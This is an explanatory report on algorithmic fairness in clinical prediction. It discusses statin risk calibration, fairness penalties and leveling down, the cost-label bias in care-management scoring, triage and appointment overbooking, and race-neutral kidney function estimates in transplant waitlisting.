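| Actual risk at an estimate of 20% | 19.4% | 20.0% | 43.6% |

The equalized-odds version overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones. This problem barely showed in its AUROC, which was 0.822, compared with 0.827 for the unconstrained version.

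A developer who compared error rates would have made the opposite choice. At the 7.5% threshold, the standard deviation of the false positive rate across the four groups fell from 9.4 percentage points in the unconstrained version to 5.4 in the equalized-odds version. Recalibration increased the standard deviation of the false negative rate from 2.0 points to 3.8. This increase is weak evidence of unfairness, because even a perfectly calibrated model usually has unequal error rates when prevalence differs between groups.

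For a patient with an actual risk of 7%, the unconstrained version would typically give an estimate just above the 7.5% threshold, and the recalibrated version one just below it. Either decision would be close to what the guideline intended, because her actual risk is only half a point below the threshold. But the equalized-odds version would also put a patient with an actual risk of 5% above the threshold. With the 27.5% reduction assumed earlier, a statin would lower her risk by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points for a patient at the threshold. She might take a daily drug for a benefit that the guideline considered large enough only in some circumstances. The equalized-odds version would also give a patient with an actual risk of 30% an estimate below 20%, so her doctor might not consider the stronger treatment.

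Group recalibration also appeared to make some estimates less accurate. Black men given an estimate of 20% before recalibration had an actual risk of 16.7%, while those given the same estimate afterward had an actual risk of 27.1%. The second figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval about 19% to 40%). The researchers fitted all four corrections on only 2,562 people, few of whom were at high risk. Developers should therefore check a correction on new patients before using it, especially in small groups.

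In March 2026, the American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* replaced the 2018 cholesterol guideline. According to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, doctors should now use the newer PREVENT risk equations, with lower treatment thresholds. Treatment is reasonable from a predicted risk of 3% after a discussion with the patient and recommended from 5%, with high-intensity statins from 10%. The experiment's figures do not apply to the new equations, but a fairness penalty that distorted estimates near 5% would cause the same kind of problem.

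### Fairness penalties across clinical tasks

An earlier study, *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020), helps show whether the statin result is specific to heart disease. It tested fairness penalties on 25 combinations of database, outcome and sensitive attribute. The databases covered about 199,000 Stanford hospital patients, 8 million people with US health insurance and 26,000 intensive care patients. The outcomes included death in the hospital, a long stay and readmission within 30 days. For each combination, the researchers tried six penalties aimed at demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds, each at ten strengths.

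The fairness penalties usually reduced the gap they targeted. But with few exceptions, strengthening the penalties for violating equal opportunity or equalized odds steadily worsened performance within every group, including the groups they were meant to help. Calibration generally worsened too. One reason is that a model can make its estimates similar across groups by ignoring information that differs between them, even when that information helps identify who is ill.

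Penalties for demographic parity had more varied effects. In one case, a penalty raised the AUROC for predicting readmission among Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69, but the evidence for this improvement is weak. The Stanford data included 7,813 Black patients, and the researchers tested the models on a random tenth of all patients. At a readmission rate of 5.8%, the test data probably included about 45 Black patients who were readmitted, which is too few to measure a difference of 0.03 reliably.

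A penalty can also increase the violation it is meant to reduce. When the researchers tried to equalize the estimates for women and men who were later readmitted, the strongest penalty raised the measured violation from 0.0056 to 0.0069. They acknowledge that penalties may exaggerate the trade-off, because other training methods set a limit on unfairness directly.

Two years later, Pfohl and colleagues tested whether fairness training led to better decisions about statins. Some of the methods they tested repeatedly gave more weight to whichever group the model predicted worst. No method consistently gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training on everyone's data. Some produced small gains by improving calibration, but those gains disappeared when the researchers adjusted the ordinary model's threshold to compensate for its miscalibration.

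A weak penalty for unequal error rates did little harm and sometimes improved calibration, but a strong one pulled everyone's estimates toward the average risk and clearly reduced net benefit in every group. Most of that loss came from miscalibration, so adjusting the thresholds could recover much of it. These results, like the argument for a shared threshold, may not hold when labels are less accurate in one group or when places are scarce.

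### When better calibration looks less fair

Recalibration can also improve a model while worsening its fairness score. Ghazalbash, Zargoush and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, found this in a model that predicts which patients will remain in the hospital after they no longer need acute care. An early warning could help staff arrange home care or a place in long-term care. The study used records of nearly nine million admissions of people aged 65 or over in Ontario, Canada.

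The original model ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.82, but greatly overestimated their risk. One round of Platt scaling, with the same correction for everyone, reduced the expected calibration error from 32 percentage points to 14, which is still large for an outcome that followed about 9% of admissions. The correction also made the errors less equal between groups, as the ratio of each disadvantaged group's calibration error to its comparison group's moved further from 1.

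That does not mean the correction harmed anyone. Suppose a model overestimates risk by 30 points in one group and 33 in the other, a ratio of 1.1. If the developer subtracts 25 points from every estimate, the errors fall to 5 and 8 points and the ratio rises to 1.6. Yet the estimates are much better for both groups, and the gap is still 3 points. Something similar may have happened in Ontario, where the overall error more than halved.

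Ghazalbash and colleagues then tried separate corrections for different groups. The most effective version fitted one correction for people living in areas with the most unstable housing and another for everyone else. It brought the ratio for women and men to 0.975, but the ratios for rural residence and housing instability remained between 1.21 and 1.36, outside the researchers' 20% limit. Correcting by sex worked almost perfectly for sex but less well for housing. A developer who recalibrates by group therefore has to choose which groups matter most, and should report each group's error as well as the ratio.

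### How equality can make patients worse off

Leveling down means reaching equality by making results worse for the better-served group without helping the worse-served one. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, illustrate it with a model that predicts lung cancer. Here is a version with invented numbers, for 100 White and 100 Black patients who will develop the disease.

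| | White patients found | Black patients found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85 | 65 | 20 |
| After flagging more Black patients | 85 | 75 | 10 |
| After flagging fewer White patients | 75 | 75 | 0 |

With the first change, the model finds ten more cancers among Black patients but also leads to some unnecessary scans. With the second, it misses ten more cancers among White patients and finds no additional ones among Black patients. The model satisfies equal opportunity only after the second change.

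If the clinic had too few scanners, the second change might free up scans for Black patients. That would be redistribution, which can be justified even though some patients are worse off. The change is leveling down only if nobody uses the freed scans to help the worse-served group.

Mittelstadt and colleagues' argument against leveling down has roughly six premises:

1. A group fairness metric measures only the difference between groups. Finding 40% of cancers in both groups satisfies equal opportunity as well as finding 90% in both.
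2. Developers who enforce a metric usually pick the most accurate model that satisfies it. This tends to worsen results for the better-served group, because changing the least certain predictions in both groups sacrifices the least accuracy.
3. In medicine, worse performance is a harm in itself. A patient whose cancer the model misses is worse off, whatever happens to other patients.
4. Some of the loss to the better-served group does nothing to help the worse-served group.
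5. Harming some patients without helping others requires a better reason than making two numbers equal.
6. Developers rarely collect or report the information that could supply such a reason.

They conclude that leveling down is rarely justified in practice and that developers should instead aim to raise performance where it is too low.

To support the second premise, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Both improved results for the worse-served group and worsened them for the better-served one. The data concerned income and credit, so this is only indirect evidence about medicine. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a study of image recognition in which most fairness methods lowered average sensitivity for every group. The clinical experiments from 2020 had similar results.

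The fourth premise needs checking case by case. A toolkit's output does not show whether one group's loss was necessary for the other's gain, especially if it reports only the gap. Developers can check by looking for a model that keeps the gain and avoids the loss. In the lung cancer example, the second row of the table shows such a model.

### Equality, priority or a minimum

Strict egalitarians believe that inequality is bad even when it has no bad effects. On this view, a Black patient has a legitimate complaint if a public screening program works less well for her through no fault of her own, and other people's better results do not remove that complaint. Equality may also have practical value. Influential patients have as much reason as anyone to demand a better program if the current one fails everyone equally, but they may never notice that it fails others if it serves them well.

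This is a serious defense, but in the example ten White patients would have their cancers missed, and the pressure for a better program might never come. The clinic could instead publish the gap and keep finding those cancers. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that most egalitarian philosophers value welfare as well as equality. Such philosophers can regard the equal result as better in one respect and still reject it as worse overall.

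One alternative to strict equality is to give priority to people who are worse off, so that a benefit to them counts for more. Another is to guarantee everyone a minimum and tolerate differences above it. Suppose a clinic must choose between a model that finds 75 cancers among White patients and 75 among Black patients, and a new one that finds 92 and 74. Under strict equality, the clinic would choose the first. If each cancer found in a Black patient counts double, the first model scores 225 and the new one 240, so the clinic would choose the new one. If the worst-served group has absolute priority, the clinic would choose the first, which finds one more cancer among Black patients but 17 fewer among White patients. If the clinic required only a minimum of 70 in each group, both models would qualify, and it could choose the new one because it finds more cancers in total.

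Mittelstadt and colleagues propose building such minimums into training or model selection as "minimum rate constraints". A developer might require a sensitivity of at least 80% in every group and then choose the most accurate model that achieves it. A model cannot meet this requirement by missing more cases in the better-served group. The requirement can still harm the group it is meant to help, because a simple way to raise sensitivity is to lower the threshold, which causes more false positives. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a scan, but if it led directly to surgery, the developer would also need to limit false positives.

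### Raising the worst-served group without loss to others

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 aim to help the worst-served group without making anyone else's results worse. Most tests of these methods involve medical images.

Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (2026) describes one such method, by Zhang and colleagues. It makes a model's certainty more similar across subgroups defined by combinations of attributes such as age and sex. On about 10,000 skin lesion images, the gap in sensitivity fell from 50 percentage points to 26, while the overall AUROC rose from 0.94 to 0.97. For glaucoma, the gap fell from 41 points to 31 and the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.72. The method uses demographic data in training but does not need it in the clinic.

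These results show that narrowing a gap need not reduce overall performance, but they do not establish that every group gained. A gap in sensitivity could shrink from 50 points to 26 because one group's sensitivity fell from 95% to 90% while the other's rose from 45% to 64%. Only separate figures for each group can rule out such a loss.

*Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) sets the stricter goal of not lowering any group's performance. It trains components specialized for particular groups and uses them selectively. In its tests on medical diagnosis, this method narrowed gaps without harming the groups compared, while ordinary fairness constraints reduced performance for both young and old patients. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) instead trains a single model and applies its penalty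 to the subgroups with the worst errors across several attributes. It reports that the model maintained its diagnostic performance.

Language models that write radiology reports have produced similar results. *FairLLaVA* (2026) reduced differences between demographic groups in chest X-ray reports while performing about as well overall as the best comparable model. Reweighing and oversampling, which repeats records from small groups, either left some gaps large or noticeably reduced quality. Several general-purpose and medical models already had small gaps, but their reports were much worse overall.

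A diagnostic model can also perform similarly across groups but poorly overall. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced differences in accuracy between groups by 69% in *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis*, but overall accuracy was only 53%. If about half of the patients had glaucoma, random guessing would be almost as accurate.

These methods can help without harm only if the original model did not already make the best possible use of its inputs for every group. If it did, different training could not improve its ranking of patients in any group. This may be why the imaging studies found gains that the statin study did not. An image model can easily learn features that work mainly for the largest group. In the statin study, which used a very large insurance database, ordinary training already worked about as well as anything else the researchers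 tried.

Separate models or components also need enough patients from each group, and the clinic usually has to know which group a patient belongs to. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) describes a sensible test for separate models: each group should do at least as well with its own model as with the shared model or another group's. If a group's own model fails this test, the developer can keep the shared model for that group.

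The same benchmark describes a method that lets a model abstain from uncertain cases and refer them to a person. This can remove a gap between groups without lowering the model's measured accuracy, because the measurement leaves out the hardest cases. The benefit to patients depends on the clinicians who take over. If the model refers 5% of cases in one group and 30% in another, and the clinic has too few specialists, the second group will wait longer for a diagnosis.

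## Do fair scores lead to equitable primary care?

Models in primary care mostly help allocate limited staff time. They influence which patients get regular calls from a nurse, who sees a doctor the same day and who waits longest. In each of these uses, a score can pass a reasonable fairness check and still direct help away from patients who need it more.

### The model that predicted costs

The best-documented case is the American care-management model whose developers used cost as a proxy label. Care-management programs give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. They are expensive, so health systems use commercial models to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such models scored about 200 million people in the US each year.

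*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of these models at a large academic hospital. The researchers had the model's inputs, label and scores, as well as the patients' later health, which outsiders can rarely obtain for a commercial product. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, all insured. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked their doctors to consider enrolling them if they scored above the 55th.

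The model used one year of insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year. Race was not an input. The model's scores were close to calibrated for cost among both Black and White patients. Among patients with the median score, average costs the following year were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

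At the same score, Black patients were sicker on average than White patients. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Test results also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score.

The two comparisons give different results because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A smaller share of their spending went to specialists and hospital surgery, and a larger share went to emergency visits and dialysis. Lack of insurance cannot explain these differences, since everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, including transport, work, child care, mistrust of the health system and doctors' own prejudices,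 but they cannot distinguish among these with their data. Whatever the cause, a model that predicts cost accurately will tend to give a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill White patient.

Comparing the share of each group that was flagged would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so the model flagged roughly 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients. Demographic parity, which compares these shares, would have made the model look biased in favor of Black patients, although Matos and colleagues suggested that such a metric might have exposed the bias. Black patients were sicker on average, with 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2 for White patients, and the difference in flagging rates was too small to reflect their greater need.

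### What a different label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate the size of the disparity. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's best-known figure, but it comes from the simulation rather than from an actual model.

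They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, each with a different label, and tested them on patients left out of training. None used race as an input. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
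| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients it selected accounted for less of the total spending than those selected by the cost model, but for almost as much of the avoidable spending (18.2%, compared with 18.7%). Avoidable spending matters here because these programs work mainly by preventing emergencies.

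Doctors influenced who enrolled, so they could have corrected the scores, but they hardly did. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the program. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, a difference well within chance (p = 0.83). Choosing those with the most predicted illness among them would have made it 26.9%.

The model's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same inputs and training method but tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

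These results are strong evidence about which patients would be selected for the program, but weaker evidence that their health would improve. The count of chronic conditions is only a proxy for need, and it still understates Black patients' need if doctors miss more of their illness. The study also did not test health systems' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from the program.

It is unclear how much practice has changed since then. In 2019, eight of the largest US health insurers declined to comment on the findings, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Obermeyer returned to the subject in June 2026 in KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, which covers the industry's progress. In November 2026, Runquist argued that US health systems were still adopting AI faster than they were building the governance needed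 to detect inequity. More than half of the hospitals using predictive AI said in 2024 that they had checked all or most of their models for bias. Such checks can miss problems, however, because the care-management model would have passed a check of its calibration against cost.

### Seventeen attempts to reduce bias

Sasseville and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of bias in primary care models, 15 of them American, including the relabeling experiment. They conclude that changing the data before training, for example by relabeling or reweighing, shows the most promise. The evidence for that ranking is thin, because support for relabeling comes from that one experiment and the only comparison with changes to the model itself comes from the statin experiment, in which enforcing equalized odds damaged calibration.

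Other attempts had encouraging results on a smaller scale. Researchers who retrained models for detecting abnormal electrocardiograms reduced differences by sex, race and age, but the models performed slightly worse. A model that assessed mental health from phone data was more accurate for men than for women until its developers adjusted the data. Another team rebuilt published models for liver disease, confirmed their high accuracy, and found that they missed more cases in women, which nobody had reported before. All of these results concern the models' errors and do not show whether patients received different care.

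The studies also concentrated on a few groups. Twelve examined race or ethnicity, usually by comparing Black patients with White patients or with everyone else, and ten compared men with women. Five looked at income or another sign of social position, two at where patients lived and one at disability. None separated sex from gender. None examined bias against Indigenous peoples, a gap that Sasseville and colleagues, who work in Canada, single out. Their search ended in November 2022, before generative AI was common in clinics, and they plan to update the review in 2027.

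### Triage when a patient contacts the practice

Patients increasingly use software before they speak to anyone at a practice. In England, online consultation systems received 8.3 million requests in October 2025, up from 2.7 million two years earlier. Some of these systems use AI to suggest how urgent a request is. A suggestion that is not urgent enough (under-triage) can delay treatment for a serious illness. One that is too urgent (over-triage) can send people to an emergency department unnecessarily and make others wait.

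Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, looked for studies that followed real primary care patients prospectively. They screened 1,428 records, searched the citations of earlier reviews, and found four studies, all of which tested tools that follow fixed rules or decision trees.

| Country | Standard for comparison | Patients compared | Main result |
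|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Nurse's assessment | 877 | 97.6% "safe", 53.7% exact agreement |
| Canada | Doctor's assessment | 300 in primary care | 85% exact agreement |
| Netherlands | Telephone nurse's advice | 126 | 81% agreement |
| US | Emergency visit within 48 hours | 950, in 1,129 sessions | Tool identified 14 of the 16 who went |

The review reports safe triage rates of 81% to 97.6%, but the studies defined "safe" differently. The Finnish tool was more cautious than the nurse for 29% of patients and less cautious for 17%. The researchers counted less cautious advice as unsafe only when the nurse considered the case urgent and the tool did not. That left 21 unsafe assessments, and a review of each found no harm. The Dutch study counted any disagreement about whether to call a doctor as an error, so its 81% may not reflect a worse tool. Alamoudi and colleagues pooled three of the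 studies and got an average of 91%, but the 95% confidence interval, 32% to 99.5%, is too wide to be useful.

None of the studies compared accuracy between social groups. Three recorded age and sex, and the American one also recorded race, ethnicity and type of insurance. The Dutch team compared men's and women's satisfaction with the app, but not how often its advice was wrong for each. Alamoudi and colleagues conclude that the data exist but the analysis is missing.

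That is only partly right, because the studies that recorded patients' demographics had few errors to compare. The Dutch app under-triaged 14 people, the Canadian tool under-triaged nine, and the American tool missed two emergency visits. Dividing so few cases by sex or race would have revealed a gap only if it was enormous. The Finnish study had 151 under-triaged patients, enough for a useful comparison, but collected no demographic data.

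The American study also had a label problem similar to the one with cost. It evaluated the tool by whether patients went to an emergency department, and 53% of those whom the tool classed as emergencies did not go within 48 hours. Some probably did not need to go. Others may have needed to but had no transport or feared the bill, and the study would have counted the tool's correct advice as a false alarm.

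These four studies provide very little evidence about machine-learning or generative tools. A rule-based tool gives the same advice to any two patients who choose the same answers. A machine-learning tool can reproduce errors in its training records, and a generative one also responds to how patients phrase their symptoms. *AI Triage in Primary Care* points out that this flexibility could help a patient who types "feeling pressure in chest" instead of a medical term. It could also lead to less urgent advice for someone who describes the same pain in a second language. In identity-swap tests, changing a patient's stated race can shift language models' triage decisions, but those tests used written cases, many of them from emergency departments.

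In 2026, NHS England announced a national rollout of AI triage through the NHS App, before anyone had published a prospective evaluation of its safety or equity. NHS England could use the rollout to collect the missing data. *AI Triage in Primary Care* suggests, for example, a review if sensitivity differs by more than five percentage points between groups. Reliably detecting a difference between 80% and 75% would take about 1,100 urgent cases in each group. A service that handles millions of requests a month could find that many, but clinicians would have to independently assess a sample of all requests, including those the tool classified as minor.

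Even a tool that was equally accurate for all its users might not give everyone equal access. Younger, richer and more educated patients use online consultations more often. If practices answer online requests first, patients who telephone or walk in could wait longer, and a comparison of the tool's errors would not include those patients.

### Overbooking and who waits

Clinics lose time when patients miss appointments, so many double-book, giving two patients the same slot and expecting one not to come. Models can now predict which patients are likely to miss a visit. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* (Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 142 health care organizations use Epic's model, although there is little independent evidence of how well it works. Some clinics use such predictions to decide whom to remind, and others to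 decide whom to double-book.

Suppose a clinic books two patients for 9:00, and each has a 60% chance of attending. Both will turn up 36% of the time, compared with 81% if each had a 90% chance, so double-booking the patients who are less likely to attend causes fewer delays. But a patient from the first pair who does turn up has a 60% chance of finding the other patient there too. If visits last 30 minutes and either patient is equally likely to go first, she will wait 9 minutes on average, whereas she would not wait if she had the slot to herself. She waits longer because other people with similar records missed their visits.

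In the US, people with low incomes are more likely to arrive late or miss appointments, and Black patients are more likely to have low incomes. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) studied a large specialty clinic where Black patients had a higher predicted risk of missing appointments. They found that state-of-the-art scheduling made Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients. Even predictions that were perfectly calibrated in both groups would lead to this disparity, because it arises when the scheduling software acts on the predictions.

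That software usually chooses the schedule with the lowest cost:

schedule cost = *a* × patients' waiting time + *b* × doctor's idle time + *c* × doctor's overtime

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* reflect how important each kind of lost time is to the clinic. The formula adds up everyone's waiting time, so the total is the same whether the waiting is shared or falls mostly on one group. Samorani and colleagues changed the first term to count only the waiting time of the racial group expected to wait longest. This eliminated the racial gap while keeping the weighted total of lost time similar. Methods that did not use race did not achieve fairness and efficiency together.

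*Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) explains why changing the objective can work better than changing the prediction. Removing zip code, income and employment from the model because they are related to race makes the predictions worse and the schedule less efficient, since these factors are also related to whether a patient can get to the clinic on time. Changing the objective keeps the accurate predictions and alters only how the clinic uses them. A clinic that did not want to use race could reserve some of the good slots, say 20%, for the third of patients with the highest risk of not attending. This would narrow the racial gap only to the extent that risk and race overlap.

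The new objective probably moved some of the waiting to other patients, since the total cost stayed about the same. That is redistribution rather than leveling down, because the group that had waited longest now waited less. The experiments used simulated data and data from one specialty clinic, so the size of the effect in general practice is unknown.

Long waits may also make the original prediction come true. Samorani warns in *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling* that patients who have a bad experience may become less engaged and miss more visits. The model would then learn from those missed visits and assign the same patients an even higher risk.

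But abolishing overbooking might not help these patients. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites research in which modest overbooking let clinics meet more of the demand for appointments than an open-access system did, though with trade-offs in overtime and waiting. The extra appointments could benefit people who struggle to get one. The same paper describes the goal of scheduling as filling slots while limiting overcrowding, but this goal does not specify which patients should bear the overcrowding that remains. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* describes another system that predicts missed visits from patients' demographic history and uses the predictions to double-book appointments.

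A clinic can use the same prediction to offer help instead. In *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows*, Alananzeh, Khabaz and Liu (2026) built models to predict missed visits at a joint-replacement clinic. The 20% of appointments with the highest predicted risk included about 60% of the missed visits, so staff could reach most of the patients likely to miss a visit by contacting one in five. The researchers propose testing this outreach, with safeguards so that a high score leads to more support and does not restrict access.

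Some evidence from a project without AI suggests that contacting patients reduces missed appointments. *Personal Phone Calls Lead to Decreased Rates of Missed Appointments* compared missed appointments at a practice for adolescents and young adults in the year before and the year after it began calling patients. The share of appointments that Black patients missed fell from 31.4% to 27.8%, while the share for White patients did not change significantly. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but the result suggests that phone calls can reduce some of the risk that these models treat as a fixed trait of the patient.

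### A study of AI in use, in Guangdong

Few studies have examined whether AI already used in primary care is associated with more equal health. In *AI-assisted hierarchical primary care and health equity among older adults*, Cheng and Jia (2026) tried to examine this in Guangdong, China, where health authorities want patients to visit a local clinic before a large hospital. They matched four primary care institutions that used AI with four that did not, and surveyed 210 patients from each group between March and December 2025. All were at least 60 and had a chronic disease. Each institution in the AI group had used at least one AI tool, such as triage, referral advice, follow-up reminders or risk warnings, for at least six months.

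Patients at the institutions with AI had 1.69 times the odds of reporting that their disease was under control (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 2.56). If 60% of the comparison patients reported this, about 72% of the patients at the AI institutions would. Patients at the AI institutions also rated their health higher and had lower odds of hospitalization (odds ratio 0.63, interval 0.39 to 0.99). These associations appeared stronger among patients with low incomes and little education, which is consistent with AI narrowing the gap.

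As Cheng and Jia state, the design cannot show that AI was responsible. The institutions chose to adopt it, and a clinic run well enough to install new software may also manage diabetes better. The researchers matched institutions on features such as location and patient and doctor numbers, but four pairs are too few to balance everything else. For example, one outstanding team of nurses could affect the results for a quarter of the AI patients.

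The 420 patients also provide less information than 420 independent people would, because patients at the same clinic share its staff and routines. If the correlation between outcomes at the same clinic were only 0.02, the sample would provide about as much information as 207 independent patients. The finding about poorer patients is even less certain, because it depends on comparing effects between even smaller groups.

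Another weakness is that the outcome measure was patients' own reports of whether their disease was under control, because the institutions' blood pressure and blood sugar records were too incomplete to compare. Regular reminders may make patients feel that their disease is better controlled, which has some value, without changing their blood pressure or lowering their risk of stroke.

The study may have missed some of the people whom digital services exclude. Investigators approached patients after a visit or another contact with the clinic, so they could not meet anyone who had given up on the booking system. Cheng and Jia also interviewed 48 staff members and managers, whose accounts suggested that older people with poor digital skills often needed staff help to benefit from the AI services. How much these patients benefit may therefore depend on how many staff a clinic can spare.

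A stronger study could randomize the order in which the next group of clinics adopts the tools. Researchers could measure blood pressure before and after adoption among all registered patients, including those who never use the tools, and estimate the effect separately for richer and poorer people.

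## Does removing race from a clinical formula make care fairer?

Most of the formulas in this debate are simple equations with a few inputs, not machine-learning systems. They matter here because researchers have measured how changing one of them affected patients' care, which they have rarely done for a learned model. They also allow a cleaner test of a popular fairness strategy, leaving out the sensitive attribute, because an equation that uses only a blood test, age and sex contains little information about race, while a large model can often infer race from its other inputs.

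### A multiplier for Black patients

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly requires injecting a tracer and taking blood samples over several hours, so doctors usually use an estimate, the eGFR, calculated from the level of creatinine in the blood. Muscles produce creatinine and the kidneys remove it, so a high level can mean failing kidneys or a lot of muscle.

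The first widely used equation for estimating kidney function (eGFR), from 1999, multiplied the result for Black patients by 1.210. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) trace this adjustment to the claim that Black people have more muscle on average, which they call a misconception. The equation's successor used a multiplier of 1.159. Laboratories typically printed two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else.

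Suppose a Black woman's creatinine, age and sex give an eGFR of 18 before any adjustment for race. The older multiplier raises this to 21.8, and the newer one to 20.9. A patient who is not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant once her eGFR is 20 or lower. The Black woman would not qualify with either multiplier, although a White woman of the same age with the same creatinine would.

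With the newer multiplier, her underlying estimate would have to fall to 17.3 before the reported figure reached 20. If it fell by two points a year, she would qualify about 16 months later than without the multiplier. The delay would put her at a disadvantage because the US system ranks candidates for kidneys from deceased donors largely by how long they have waited, and the average wait is three to five years.

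The multiplier was meant to make estimates equally accurate on average in both groups, which is a reasonable fairness goal. But it applied the same correction to every Black patient, regardless of build. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient for Race*, studied 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and found that commonly used estimates poorly matched directly measured kidney function. Without the multiplier, patients' estimated filtration rates fell below 20 sooner.

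### Giving back lost waiting time

In 2021, a task force of two US kidney organizations recommended an equation for estimating kidney function without race. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplants, banned race-based estimates of kidney function from July 2022. The ban helped future candidates, but the old formulas had already delayed the start of waiting time for some Black candidates on the list. In January 2023, OPTN ordered every transplant program to look for these candidates.

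Lyden, Miller and colleagues describe the rule in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*. A program had to document a past eGFR that was above 20 with the race term and would have been 20 or lower without it. The candidate's waiting time then started on the date of that result. The woman with estimates of 18 and 20.9 would qualify.

Khazanchi and colleagues measured the effect in a March 2026 *JAMA Internal Medicine* study. According to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026), the data covered 181,314 adults on the kidney transplant waiting list, including 56,344 Black adults. Programs credited 21,119 candidates with a median of 1.7 years of waiting time, and about 51,000 years in total.

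The researchers followed transplant rates from January 2022 to June 2025 and used an interrupted time series to test for a jump when the policy began. Among Black candidates, the rate rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). Among all other candidates, it changed by −0.6 (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 0.7), which is consistent with no change. Afterward, both rates fell by about 0.10 transplants per 1,000 listings each month.

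This is good evidence that the correction worked, because a gradual trend would not produce a sudden jump in only one group. The ban on race-based estimates six months earlier may have contributed.

The evidence that nobody else lost out is weaker. The study included about 2.2 other candidates for every Black candidate. If every extra transplant had come at someone else's expense, the others' rate would have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000, which is outside the interval. But a fall of 1.8 is within it, and would offset about three-quarters of Black candidates' gain. In *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*, Oza (2026) reports Khazanchi's own caution that other candidates' rates may have held up because more kidneys became available.

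Official figures in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) show that kidney transplants rose from 49,296 in the two years before the July 2022 ban to 54,621 in the two years after it. They rose by 18% among Black recipients and 4% among White recipients. When supply is growing, a non-Black candidate can lose priority and still have as good a chance of a transplant as before, because the extra kidneys that would have improved her chances go to someone else. That would not make the correction unfair, since the old formulas had given her an advantage over Black candidates who were just as ill.

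Li's figures also show why a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. The probability of receiving a deceased donor's kidney within a year of listing rose from 23.7% to 26.9% for Black candidates. It rose about as much for Asian candidates, from 18.0% to 21.3%, although the multiplier had never applied to them.

It is still unclear whether the policy has saved lives, although Obayemi and colleagues write that it undoubtedly has. Deaths on the waiting list fell among Black candidates after the 2022 ban, from 5.1 to 4.3 per 100 patient-years, but they also fell in every other group. Lyden and colleagues found no apparent difference in mortality between Black and other candidates after the correction began. Most candidates who had received extra time were still waiting for a kidney, so a difference could appear later.

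### Who could prove the delay

The correction depended on old laboratory results, and many patients could not produce them. Obayemi and colleagues examined the records of 274 Black candidates at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago whom the national system had identified for review. Only 109 received a correction, and the center could find no qualifying results for another 104. Of the rest, 26 had already received a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died. The candidates who received a correction gained an average of 2.7 years of waiting time, and one gained 21 years.

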